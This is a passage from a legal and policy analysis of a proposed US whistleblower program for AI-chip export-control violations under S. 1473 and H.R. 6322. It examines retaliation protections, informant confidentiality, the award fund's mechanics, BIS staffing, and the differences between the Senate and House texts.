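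A company that learns of a violation late can also lose the lower penalty for disclosing it first. BIS fined Bosch, which disclosed its own violations, half the value of the goods, while Applied Materials paid twice the value. Other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. According to Morrison Foerster, Extreme Networks did not qualify for the Justice Department's policy of declining to prosecute companies that disclose their own violations, because it came forward only when press coverage was imminent. An employee's report to BIS could put a company in a similar position.

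Section 1761(d) of ECRA provides that a good compliance program should ordinarily count in a company's favor when BIS sets a civil fine. Congress would contradict itself if it encouraged companies to build such programs and then paid employees to bypass them.

Grunewald answers that reward programs can include safeguards, citing four from the Securities and Exchange Commission's program. The commission requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true, and it can ban people who file frivolous reports. It also favors whistleblowers who first raise concerns inside the company, and it can pay them even if the company then reports itself. The Senate bill contains versions of only the first two safeguards, so his answer applies less well to it than to the commission's program.

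The missing safeguards would affect ordinary employees most. A salesperson doesn't have to report internally to be eligible, gets no credit for doing so and could lose the award if the company then reaches BIS first, so the safest way to protect a claim is to go to BIS immediately. Congress could remove much of the incentive to skip internal reporting by letting employees who report internally still count as first if the company then goes to BIS.

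But internal reporting works only if the people who receive the report are willing to act, and prosecutors say a Super Micro board member took part in that diversion. BIS says the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for Applied Materials' illegal shipments no longer work for the company. An employee who had reported those shipments internally might have been complaining to the people who approved them. The settlement requires the company to provide an anonymous reporting mechanism, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$252 million penalty highlights consequences of misunderstanding regulations* (2026).

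Rewards could even improve internal compliance systems, since managers would know that an employee they ignored could go to BIS. That pressure would be greatest at large exporters, which have compliance departments and the money to pay fines. The bill can't undermine compliance at a shell company created to smuggle servers, because such a company has no compliance system.

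## Protection against retaliation and exposure

The U.S. Senate text bars employers from retaliating against informants and restricts what officials may reveal about the source of a tip. It does so because an employer can fire an informant the day it learns of the report, possibly years before any award arrives.

### What employers may not do

An employer may not fire, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower, or discriminate in any other way in the terms and conditions of employment. The ban applies when the employer acts because the whistleblower lawfully did one of these things:

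- Reported violations to the employer or to a law enforcement agency.
- Gave information to the Secretary under the program.
- Started, testified in or helped with an investigation or legal case related to that information.

Protection doesn't depend on qualifying for an award. An employee who reports what BIS already knows would receive no award, but that employee and a compliance officer whom the bill bars from payment could both still sue over a dismissal.

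Whistleblowers don't have to be right to be protected. The bill requires only information about a "possible violation", and people lose protection only if they know that what they report is false. A warehouse worker who honestly mistakes unrestricted servers for restricted ones would still be protected.

The employee would have to show that the report was the reason for the punishment. Courts ordinarily read "because of" to mean that the employer would not have punished the employee without the report. A company could still fire a driver for taking part in smuggling, but that explanation would be hard to believe if it kept the manager who gave the orders. Employees who report anonymously would also need evidence that the employer knew or suspected who they were.

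The ban on retaliation covers only employment, so an independent trucker who loses customers for reporting smuggling would probably have no claim. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting it, but the Senate text has no equivalent rule. An employer could argue that copying its invoices in breach of a contract was not a "lawful act".

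### Suing an employer

Under the bill, employees could sue in federal district court without first complaining to a government agency. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at public companies, requires them to complain to the Labor Department first, within 180 days. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains this requirement in *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2024).

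The Senate text gives employees two deadlines for suing over retaliation, one six years after the retaliation and the other three years after they knew, or should have known, the important facts. No one may sue more than ten years after the retaliation. The text is unclear on whether missing only one of the first two deadlines bars a suit.

Suppose a company fires an engineer in January 2028, and the engineer discovers in January 2033 that a tip to BIS was the reason. The engineer has until January 2034 to sue if missing either deadline bars the suit, or until January 2036 if the later deadline counts. The second reading is more plausible, because under the first the ten-year limit would never matter.

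An employee who wins would get their job back with the seniority they would otherwise have had, plus twice the back pay owed, with interest. The employer would also pay litigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorneys' fees.

For example, suppose an employee earning $120,000 a year is dismissed, spends six months out of work and then takes a job paying $80,000. If the court rules 18 months after the dismissal, the employee has lost $60,000 in the first six months and $40,000 in the following year. Courts usually subtract what someone earned elsewhere, so back pay would be $100,000. The employer would owe double that, $200,000, plus interest and legal costs.

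The bill's remedies might not make up for a ruined career. The bill doesn't mention compensation for distress or a damaged reputation, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley covers "special damages" as well as back pay. Getting the job back also helps little when the whistleblower's boss ran the smuggling, and a shell company may have no money to pay a judgment.

Some employees might be unable to take their retaliation claims to court, because many American employment contracts require private arbitration and the Senate text doesn't exempt these claims. The bill is modeled on the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law that created the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program. In *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014), another federal appeals court sent a Dodd-Frank retaliation claim to arbitration.

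BIS could argue that it has the power to fine an employer for retaliating, even if the employee never sues. The bill doesn't expressly require BIS to punish retaliation, but it would put the ban on retaliation in the same part of ECRA as the export controls, and BIS can fine people who violate that part.

### Employees who complain only to their employer

The ban protects a "whistleblower" who reports violations to an employer. But the bill defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary. An employee who has told only a supervisor does not meet that definition, so the ban does not protect them.

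The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owned data centers, said the company fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018), a note for Congress, explains that Dodd-Frank defined a whistleblower as someone who informs the commission, but its retaliation ban also covered disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, which include internal reports.

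All nine justices ruled against Somers. The Court held that when a statute defines a term, "we must follow that definition." It also considered Dodd-Frank's purpose of getting people to report violations to the commission. Somers argued that following the definition would leave the reference to Sarbanes-Oxley with little effect. The Court answered that the reference would still protect someone who reported to both the company and the commission and suffered retaliation for the internal report. Reporting to both was probably common, since about 80 percent of the people who received awards from the commission in 2016 had reported internally first.

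The same reasoning would probably defeat a claim under S. 1473 by an employee who had complained only internally. The employee would have a somewhat better argument than Somers did, because the Senate text lists reports to an employer directly instead of referring to another law. A court might doubt that senators would list those reports but leave most of them unprotected. But the clause still has a use under the narrow reading, since it protects people who also report to BIS. There is also no committee report to suggest that senators meant something broader than the definition.

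The gap also affects people who go only to other authorities. The ban covers reports to "a law enforcement agency", but someone who told only the FBI about a diversion would not meet the definition of a whistleblower. That person could argue that the FBI passed the information to BIS, but the text doesn't make clear whether that would count.

In *Digital Realty*, the Court also noted that Somers had not informed the commission before his dismissal. A salesperson who complained to a manager on Monday, lost the job on Tuesday and contacted BIS on Wednesday would therefore probably be too late to be protected. If the salesperson had contacted BIS on Sunday, the ban would cover a dismissal for Monday's complaint, even if the manager never knew about the tip.

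This is a particular problem for compliance officers. An officer who reported internally and then waited 120 days to become eligible for an award before contacting BIS would have no protection under the bill during the wait, when the people accused would already know who had complained.

According to Vanatko, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce favored the narrow reading of Dodd-Frank because a broader one would allow more expensive lawsuits against companies. Other commentators expected the ruling to send employees straight to the commission, which could also cost companies more. S. 1473 would probably send employees straight to BIS, because its rules on original information already favor those who report there first.

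State laws fill part of the gap. California, where Nvidia and Super Micro have their headquarters, protects employees who tell a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law. Texas, where the main Gatekeeper defendant ran his company, gives private employees much less protection. The House text would protect more people than the Senate text.

### Workers outside the United States

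Under the presumption against extraterritorial application, American courts assume that an act of Congress applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The presumption avoids conflict with other countries' laws and reflects the idea that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind.

Courts apply the presumption in two steps. They first ask whether Congress "affirmatively and unmistakably" extended the provision to conduct abroad. If it did not, they identify what the provision focuses on and ask whether the relevant conduct happened in the United States. If it did, the case can go ahead even if other events took place abroad.

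The Second Circuit applied the presumption to a whistleblower's retaliation claim in *Liu v. Siemens AG* (2014). Liu Meng-Lin, a citizen and resident of Taiwan, worked for a Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, a German company whose shares traded in New York. He claimed that Siemens had violated Dodd-Frank by firing him for reporting misconduct. The court found no sign that Congress meant the retaliation ban to apply abroad. Because all the events related to his disclosures had happened outside the United States, he could not sue under Dodd-Frank.

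American parent companies and American citizenship have not changed the result in later cases. In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), a US citizen working for Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong had raised concerns with superiors in New York. Another appeals court rejected his Sarbanes-Oxley claim because he worked abroad for a foreign subsidiary under a contract governed by Hong Kong law. His allegation that people in the United States had organized the retaliation did not alter the court's decision.

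Tayo Daramola, a Canadian working from Montreal for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary, had even closer connections to the United States. He had American supervisors, managed projects for American colleges and used servers in California. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank after reporting suspected fraud. In *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against him because his employer, home and contract were all Canadian. It noted that every court to consider the question had found that neither law's ban on retaliation applied abroad.

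These rulings don't interpret S. 1473, but its retaliation ban copies much of Dodd-Frank's wording. The best argument for a broader reach is that the bill's definition of a whistleblower includes people who are not US citizens. But that part of the definition concerns nationality, not place of work, and could refer to people such as a Malaysian citizen working in Texas.

An informant could also argue that Congress had conduct abroad in mind, because ECRA controls re-exports between foreign countries. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that ECRA's foreign reach might instead hurt the informant's case. Other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank expressly apply abroad, and the court took this as evidence that Congress would have said so in the retaliation bans if it had wanted them to apply abroad too.

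A Malaysian accountant fired by a Malaysian intermediary for tipping off BIS would therefore probably have no claim under the bill. The same is probably true of an engineer who works for an American server maker through its Taiwanese subsidiary. But the Ninth Circuit left room for cases in which an employee has an especially close relationship with the American parent. An American on a short assignment to Taiwan, still under a California contract, might qualify.

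Local law may not help either. Malaysia's Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, covers reports to Malaysian enforcement agencies, not US ones. Even if Congress expressly extended the ban on retaliation abroad, an American judge would struggle to make a company in Penang rehire a fired whistleblower.

The award is easier to extend across borders than the protection against retaliation, since BIS can pay people wherever they work. Foreign informants could earn millions under the bill but would have little protection if their employers found out.

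### Informants inside China

People in China could face prosecution as well as dismissal. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids them to give data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. An engineer who sent BIS a list of serial numbers from a company database in Shenzhen would probably break this law, which punishes this with fines.

Espionage charges would be far more serious. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes giving state secrets or intelligence to foreign organizations with five to ten years in prison, or up to life in especially serious cases. Since 2023 the Anti-Espionage Law has also covered other documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase it leaves vague. The serial numbers would very likely qualify if the servers belonged to a military research institute, the kind of user the bill's sponsors worry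 about most, but might not if the owner were an online shop.

An award could increase a whistleblower's legal risk, because Chinese law also covers people who sell such information to foreigners. The employer might also sue under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which bars people from helping to carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese companies and lets those companies seek damages.

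How Chinese authorities would treat a tip to BIS is uncertain, but they have detained people for collecting commercial information. In March 2023, police in Beijing detained five Chinese employees of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients. The authorities later fined the firm for conducting surveys without approval, and the last of the five were not free until 2025. These employees worked openly for a business, so a secret informant for a US enforcement agency could expect harsher treatment.

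The bill offers such a person no visa, relocation or help with legal costs in China, though US authorities can already obtain a small number of visas for informants in criminal cases. The bill also promises updates every 90 days, which could be dangerous if BIS sent them to someone in China. An informant could reduce that risk by having an American lawyer receive them.

### How an informant's identity could emerge

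Commerce Department staff may not disclose anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity, including information other than a name. For example, if only three people had access to a loading bay, a photograph taken there could identify the person who took it.

The bill also exempts this information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. Without an exemption, a smuggler's lawyer could ask BIS for the tip that started a case and argue over what the bureau had to release. A new exemption must cite the Freedom of Information Act's exemption clause to take effect, and the bill does so. BIS might still have to release other parts of the file, so it would need to remove details that pointed to the informant.

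The confidentiality rule allows disclosures under the Privacy Act, the main law on federal records about individuals. That act has exceptions for court orders and congressional committees, among others, and the bill adds several more.

| Who could learn the identity | When | Duty of secrecy in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| The accused person or company | When the law requires disclosure in a public case | None |
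| A grand jury, potential witnesses or potential defendants | During a criminal investigation | None |
| US law enforcement, security agencies and regulators | When BIS finds that sharing is necessary | Same as for the Commerce Department |
| Foreign police | When BIS finds that sharing is necessary | Whatever assurances BIS considers appropriate |

A criminal trial is the most obvious way an informant could be exposed. The Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, so informants who testify must face the people they accused. Even informants who don't testify may lose their anonymity. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must sometimes identify an informant whose evidence could help the defense, or drop the case.

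Informants whose tips lead agents to good records may never have to testify. If invoices and bank transfers prove the diversion, prosecutors have less need for testimony from the bookkeeper who told them where to look. A settlement also avoids a trial, and both BIS and companies often have reasons to settle.

The informant could be exposed much earlier, though. The bill preserves the Attorney General's ability to show evidence to a grand jury, the citizens who decide in private whether to bring serious federal charges. Prosecutors may also share it with potential witnesses or defendants during the investigation. To persuade a warehouse manager to cooperate, an agent might show them a photograph of relabeled servers. The manager could work out who took it, months before anyone was charged.

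Sharing with other US agencies is less dangerous because they have to follow the same confidentiality rule. It is often necessary, since the FBI and Homeland Security investigate many smuggling cases. The list of permitted recipients includes "a self-regulatory organization", a term from financial law for bodies such as the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Export controls have no obvious equivalent, so the phrase probably comes from the law on the Securities and Exchange Commission's program.

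Foreign police are a greater concern. Suppose a worker in Penang sends BIS photos of servers bound for China. BIS cannot search a Malaysian warehouse itself, so it might give the photos to the Malaysian police. An officer could then tip off the owner, or prosecutors could charge the worker with breaking Malaysian secrecy law. BIS would decide what assurances to seek but would have little power to enforce them. The bill doesn't require BIS to ask the worker's permission or to warn them.

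The bill sets no penalty for an official who reveals an informant's name, and it gives the informant no right to sue the government for the disclosure. The Privacy Act provides some remedies, but only to US citizens and permanent residents. The worker in Penang would have no remedy under either law.

The bill also doesn't forbid employers to look for the informant, for example by searching email logs, provided that they don't threaten, harass or otherwise punish a whistleblower. An employee who sues over retaliation would usually have to use their own name, which future employers could find in public court records.

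## The fund for awards and the bureau's capacity to handle tips

Awards would come from a new Treasury account, the Export Compliance Accountability Fund. Its only income would be fines from cases that whistleblowers helped to make, so it would start empty.

### How the Fund would work

Under the U.S. Senate text, a fine counts if BIS collects it in a case that began with a whistleblower's original information or "depends on" it. An amount equal to the whole fine then goes into the Fund. BIS may spend that money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it, but only on:

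- Awards to whistleblowers.
- Running the program, which includes investigating reports, training staff in confidentiality and maintaining the portal.
- Export enforcement in general, once BIS has paid all outstanding awards.

At the end of each federal fiscal year, on 30 September, any money left in the Fund goes to the Treasury's general fund, except the estimated cost of outstanding awards.

Suppose a distributor pays a $30 million fine, the award is 20 percent of the fine, and running the program costs $4 million that year. The result depends on whether BIS pays the award before the year ends.

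| | Award paid by 30 September | Award still undecided on 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Into the Fund | $30 million | $30 million |
| Award | $6 million paid | $6 million held back |
| Program costs | $4 million | $4 million |
| General export enforcement | Up to $20 million | Nothing |
| To the Treasury | Whatever BIS has not spent of the $20 million | $20 million |

BIS would therefore have a reason to decide awards quickly. But even one unpaid award in an unrelated case would keep it from spending on general enforcement. If tips led to a steady flow of fines, BIS might almost always have an award left to pay.

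The bill doesn't define "outstanding". The word could mean only awards that BIS has approved but not yet paid, which would free the money sooner. But the bill's reference to an estimated amount suggests that it also covers undecided claims, since BIS wouldn't need to estimate an award it had already set.

If BIS underestimates an award, the informant could have to wait for the rest of it. For example, if BIS held back $3 million of a fine and then set the award at $6 million, the other $3 million would have to come from a later fine because the remainder of the first would already be in the Treasury. The House text provides for a $100 million reserve, which would make this less likely. The Senate text also doesn't rank awards ahead of program costs, so BIS could spend a small fine on investigating other tips before it paid the informant whose tip led to the fine.

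### BIS's financial interest in fines and awards

BIS would decide whether to pay an award and could keep some of what it didn't pay. If it refused the $6 million award in the example, it would have $6 million more for enforcement, and the informant could not appeal. A tip from a compliance officer whom the bill bars from payment would likewise bring in the whole fine without an award to pay. But BIS has a longer-term interest in paying, because informants would stop coming forward if it gained a reputation for refusing.

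The Fund could also influence which cases BIS pursues. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the program, warns in its *Issue Brief* that BIS might seek unjust penalties if it could spend the money on enforcement in general. It recommends limiting the Fund to awards and the program's core functions. The Senate text still allows the broader spending.

The Fund would more likely lead BIS to favor cases that bring in money than to impose unjust penalties. A civil fine on a solvent exporter would add to the Fund, while seizing a shipment or imprisoning a smuggler would not. The year-end transfer limits this temptation because it would keep BIS from building up savings.

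### Criminal fines and the Crime Victims Fund

Most federal criminal fines go to the Crime Victims Fund, which Congress created in the Victims of Crime Act of 1984. The fund pays for victim services and compensation, largely through grants to states. It held more than $3.5 billion in December 2025, according to the Office for Victims of Crime's *Crime Victims Fund* page.

The U.S. Code's *Crime Victims Fund* section, 34 U.S.C. 20101, directs fines from people convicted of federal crimes to the victims' fund, with a short list of exceptions, such as certain fines that go to the Postal Service. S. 1473 would add the new export fund to that list, which suggests that senators expected it to receive some criminal fines. But the bill also keeps any money due to the Crime Victims Fund out of the export fund.

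Read alone, the two provisions are circular. The victims' fund and the export fund would each exclude criminal fines that belong in the other.

Under the bill's rule on deposits, criminal fines would probably not qualify for the export fund and would go to victims, as they do now. The rule covers only fines "collected by the Secretary" in an action "brought by the Secretary". The Justice Department brings criminal cases, and the Office for Victims of Crime lists US Attorneys' offices, federal courts and the Bureau of Prisons as the collectors of the money.

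On this reading the provisions don't conflict, but the new exception has no effect, because it applies only to fines from convictions and the civil fines that BIS imposes don't come from convictions. Courts dislike readings that leave part of a law without effect, so BIS could argue that Congress meant criminal export fines to go into the Fund. But BIS would then have to explain why both references to the Secretary don't rule this out, so criminal fines probably would not go into the Fund.

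Settlements with prosecutors raise a similar problem. Since 2021, money from deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements has gone to the Crime Victims Fund if it would otherwise have gone to the Treasury's general fund. S. 1473 doesn't amend that provision. The criminal fine of about $488,000 that Extreme Networks agreed to pay in October 2026 would presumably go to the Crime Victims Fund even if a whistleblower had started the case.

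A whistleblower can earn an award based on a criminal fine, but the fine itself would not go into the Fund. A $5 million criminal fine under ECRA could justify an award of $500,000 to $1.5 million, which BIS would have to pay out of another company's civil fine. IAPS noticed this gap in an earlier version of the bill and thought that including criminal penalties would strengthen the Fund modestly. The effect would be modest because civil fines under ECRA can be far larger than criminal ones.

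### Paying for the program before fines arrive

Until the Fund receives its first deposit, BIS must pay the program's expenses from its existing budget, and it must always pay for advertising from its regular budget. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, BIS would have to open the program and its portal by the end of April 2027, and have a plan to publicize the program by the time the portal opened. The publicity would therefore attract tips while the Fund was still empty.

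The first fine could take years to reach the fund. Seagate's first payment to BIS was due about three years after the company announced that it would keep supplying Huawei. At that pace, a tip received in May 2027 would lead to a first deposit around June 2030, though a simpler case could settle much sooner.

IAPS expected the Fund to need perhaps one or two years to build up enough money, because the government already collects penalties fairly consistently, with an annual median of $29 million since fiscal 2011. That estimate looks optimistic under the Senate text, because fines from cases without a whistleblower would not go into the Fund.

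BIS might be able to build up the Fund sooner by using fines from cases that began with older tips, because the deposit rule depends on when BIS collects the fine, not when the tip arrived. If an old call to the hotline started a case that BIS settles in 2027, BIS could argue that the fine belongs in the Fund. That reading fits the bill's text, but the caller would have to meet the bill's definition of a whistleblower and the information would have to be original.

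The duty to use the regular budget ends with the first deposit, however small. The bill has no rule for a later shortfall in the Fund. BIS could presumably keep investigating tips with its regular enforcement budget, as it does today, but informants might have to wait for their awards.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does not appear to have published a cost estimate for S. 1473 or H.R. 6322. It normally prepares one when a committee approves a bill, and no Senate committee voted on S. 1473. Its estimates for other BIS bills give a rough idea of staff costs. The CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the average compensation of a BIS employee at $240,000 a year. For a bill that would let BIS hire up to 25 experts, the CBO expected costs of about $10 million in a typical year, including some administrative expenses.

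Employing ten people to run the portal and sort reports would cost $2.4 million a year at $240,000 each, or about 1 percent of BIS's budget for fiscal 2026. BIS could afford that without the Fund, but investigating the credible reports would cost more.

### BIS's budget and staff

Congress raised the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, from $191 million to $235 million. That was well short of the $303 million requested in the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million, and the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full amount. Both chambers must still agree on a final version.

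Most of the increase would go to enforcement. The enforcement figures in the table come from Kessler's July testimony.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. BIS had about 150 in 2025, so this would nearly triple the force. The request would also fund 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases.

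Investigating chip smuggling requires officials abroad who can inspect sites such as the warehouse in Penang. According to a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, only 11 export control officers held foreign posts in 2025. Kessler's figure of 25 may include other enforcement staff, so the two numbers don't necessarily show growth. The bill also reports more than 1,400 checks on foreign buyers in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. With so few checks, a tip that identifies a warehouse is valuable, but someone still has to go there to follow it up.

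BIS's headcount has meanwhile fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026. That implies a staff of about 430. The 2027 request covers 1,077 positions, two and a half times as many. BIS hoped to add 100 people by July.

Senator Warren cited a similar figure of roughly 20 percent in a July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), but her figure covers the whole Commerce Department. She asked BIS how many of its own employees had left and how many it had replaced.

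Many of the losses were in Export Administration, the unit that handles licences. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the unit's 218 employees had gone, including at least 15 licensing officers. The losses also affect the handling of tips, because when an informant sends a photograph of a server, a specialist has to determine whether the chips inside needed a licence for that buyer and destination. Kessler asked for 38 more positions for such work, far fewer than he wanted for agents.

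Even with more money, BIS would need time to recruit and train staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Commerce Department plan its workforce further ahead, and the department agreed.

### Would tips overwhelm BIS?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has more leads than it can pursue. In its 2026 budget submission, it reported an average of 19 leads for each enforcement officer, on top of open cases. If that average covers about 150 agents, BIS had almost 3,000 leads. A program that produced 5,000 tips a year would overwhelm those agents.

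IAPS replies that whistleblowers would bring better leads as well as more of them, with context and evidence that investigators would otherwise have to find themselves. It cites a case in Singapore, where authorities arrested three people in March 2025 over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip. The case shows that a single tip can open a very large investigation, but the informant came forward without any reward from BIS, so it doesn't show what kind of tips a reward would add.

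An invoice that names the Chinese buyer could replace months of work on shipping records. But nobody can know before the program opens how many poor tips BIS would have to read for each good one. The perjury rule might discourage people from lying, but honest people could still send in mistaken tips.

The Fund could also pay for the extra work. If 500 new tips a year led to 100 investigations, and each agent handled 6 to 10 cases, as agents at comparable agencies do, BIS would need 10 to 17 more agents, at a cost of roughly $2.4 million to $4 million a year. A $30 million fine would leave $24 million after a 20 percent award, more than enough to cover a year's cost. With 5,000 tips and 1,000 investigations, BIS would need 100 to 167 more agents at $24 million to $40 million a year, and the same fine would cover only the low end of that range.

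Fines are also an unreliable way to pay salaries. Kessler put BIS's total penalties for 2024 at $16 million. If whistleblowers had started every case and the companies had paid in full, the Fund would have had about $12.8 million after 20 percent awards, enough for 53 employees. BIS could not save the surplus from a good year for a bad one, because the Treasury would take it each September. BIS could more safely spend the money on temporary help, such as translators and contractors, or on the wages of existing agents while they worked on tips.

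Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that fines would cover the cost of new enforcement agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* reports his claim that agents bring in three to ten times what they cost. The return in fiscal 2025 was lower. BIS enforcement had $87 million and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, or 2.2 times its funding, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. One case, Cadence, accounted for $95 million in civil penalties. These returns give Congress a reason to fund more agents, but most of the money would go to the Treasury or to crime victims, not to BIS.

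The risk of overload is therefore greatest in the first few years, when publicity would bring in tips but BIS would have collected few fines. BIS would then depend on its regular budget, and even the full 2027 request might leave little room for new tips. In 2025, 150 agents carried about 23 cases each. If 440 agents shared that load, each would have about 8 cases, which is normal at comparable agencies but doesn't count any new tips.

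The duty to investigate every credible report could also take BIS's time away from its own work. BIS has no such duty or deadline for a lead that its analysts find in customs data, so that lead might have to wait behind a weaker tip.

The cheapest way to protect BIS's capacity to handle tips would be to hire analysts to sort them. The analysts could spot duplicates and match tips with leads that BIS already had. Ten analysts would cost less than a tenth of the $35 million increase in enforcement funding in fiscal 2026. BIS would need to hire them before the portal opened, when the Fund could not yet pay for them.

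## How the Senate and House texts differ

The bill has four main versions. Senators Rounds and Warner introduced the first, S. 1473, in April 2025, and Representative Kean introduced a House bill, H.R. 6322, that November. The Senate passed a rewritten S. 1473 in May 2026, and Kean filed a revised House text in June. All four versions ban retaliation, give BIS 60 days to assess a report, and offer whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the collected fine. They differ on whether BIS has to pay the award, which fines count, and which employees can sue.

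### What the Senate changed before passing the bill

The bill introduced in the U.S. Senate gave BIS 180 days to finish an investigation, unless it found the case "particularly complex". Including the 60 days for assessing the report, BIS would have had eight months from tip to result. The version that passed requires only that BIS act urgently and finish in "a reasonable amount of time". Chip cases often take years, so BIS would probably have declared most of them complex anyway. Whistleblowers lost a deadline they could cite, but they may benefit from BIS having more time, because if it closes a case for lack of evidence, there is no fine and no award.

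The Senate changed how often BIS must update whistleblowers from every 30 days to every 90. With 500 open reports, BIS would send about 6,000 updates a year on a 30-day schedule and about 2,000 on a 90-day one. The Senate also let BIS decline to say whether an investigation exists, so whistleblowers might learn less from each update.

The requirement to submit information under penalty of perjury is also new. It gives BIS some protection against invented tips, though lying to a federal agency was already a crime. It adds little risk for honest informants, and those abroad don't need an American notary because federal law accepts a signed declaration with the required wording.

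The first version's definition of a whistleblower excluded federal employees acting within the scope of their duties and people on the Treasury Department's list of blocked persons. The Senate also excluded people on the Entity List and the Denied Persons List, so BIS would not have to pay someone it has itself penalized. People on any of these lists would lose the 60-day review and the protection against retaliation, as well as any award.

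The portal now has to accept reports about goods as well as about violators, so a warehouse worker could report suspicious crates without knowing who owns them. BIS may now update an existing portal instead of building a new one.

Senators added forfeitures to the program's purposes but not to the clause on awards. The first version mentioned only fines in both places, so the mismatch looks like an unfinished edit. Under this text, BIS could invite tips about goods it could seize, but informants would have no clear right to payment for them.

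Under the first version, any money left in the Fund after BIS had paid the year's expenses went to the Treasury, even if a large award was still undecided. The Senate text now lets BIS hold back the estimated cost of outstanding awards, which makes it more likely that a whistleblower whose claim BIS approves in October will get paid.

The other change keeps money out of the export fund if it belongs to the Crime Victims Fund or to a second fund, for victims of state-sponsored terrorism. The first version already amended the Victims of Crime Act to make room for the export fund, and senators kept that amendment when they added the new exception, so the two provisions now refer to each other. The exception came later, which supports the reading that criminal fines should stay with victims. That reading would leave less money for BIS to run the program and for whistleblowers.

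Most of these changes resemble provisions already in H.R. 6322, including the two BIS lists, the looser investigation deadline and the protection for victims' funds. H.R. 6322 did not include the perjury rule or the 90-day updates. Rounds and Warner had presumably read the House bill by May 2026, so they probably left out its mandatory awards and broader employee protections on purpose, though they do not appear to have said why. Another senator may have asked for the omissions in return for not objecting to the bill.

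### Whether Kean's June text is the one the committee approved

Kean's June text gives BIS 180 days to establish the program, instead of the 120 in the bill he introduced, and no longer excludes people on the Entity List. It now lets BIS consider any other relevant factor when setting an award. It also adds a power to issue rules and a clause preserving whistleblowers' rights under other laws and union agreements.

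The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that members adopted one amendment to H.R. 6322 by voice vote on 22 April and then approved the bill. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the amendment, which had previously been Kean's. The summary gives the amendment's number, 56, but not its contents. The June text probably includes it, since Kean filed that text only eight weeks later and would have had little reason to drop his own changes. But he could have made further changes in June, so the 43 to 1 vote doesn't prove that the committee approved every clause of the text below.

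### The two texts compared

The table compares the bill the Senate passed with the text that Kean filed with the House Rules Committee.

| | Senate text | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Program begins | Within 120 days of enactment | Within 180 days |
| Awards | BIS may pay | BIS must pay |
| Smallest fine that counts | No minimum | Above $1 million |
| Violations before enactment | Not mentioned | Count if the report comes after enactment |
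| Cases by other agencies | Not mentioned | BIS may pay for "related actions" |
| Information that also reaches BIS through someone else | Not original | Original if the whistleblower was its source |
| Two or more informants | Joint reporters split the award equally | BIS decides the shares, including for separate reports |
| Oath | Required for an award | Not required |
| People on the Entity List | Excluded | Not excluded |
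| Updates | Every 90 days | First within 60 days, then every 180 |
| Employer obstructs contact with Commerce | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Employee reports only internally | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Money the Fund keeps at year-end | Estimated cost of outstanding awards | $100 million, or the cost of pending awards if greater |
| Criminal fines owed to victims | Kept out of the Fund, but with a conflicting amendment to the victims' law | Protected by a single clause |

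Many provisions are nearly identical. Both texts bar the same kinds of compliance staff from awards, with the same 120-day exception, and offer the same remedies for retaliation. The House text excludes somewhat more accountants, because its exclusion applies to any engagement that federal law requires, not just those under securities law.

### Awards

The House text's "must pay" would give whistleblowers more certainty and remove BIS's temptation to keep all of a large fine, though BIS could still choose the percentage. If BIS wrongly refused to pay, the whistleblower would have a stronger argument than under the Senate text, but would still face ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review, which the House text keeps.

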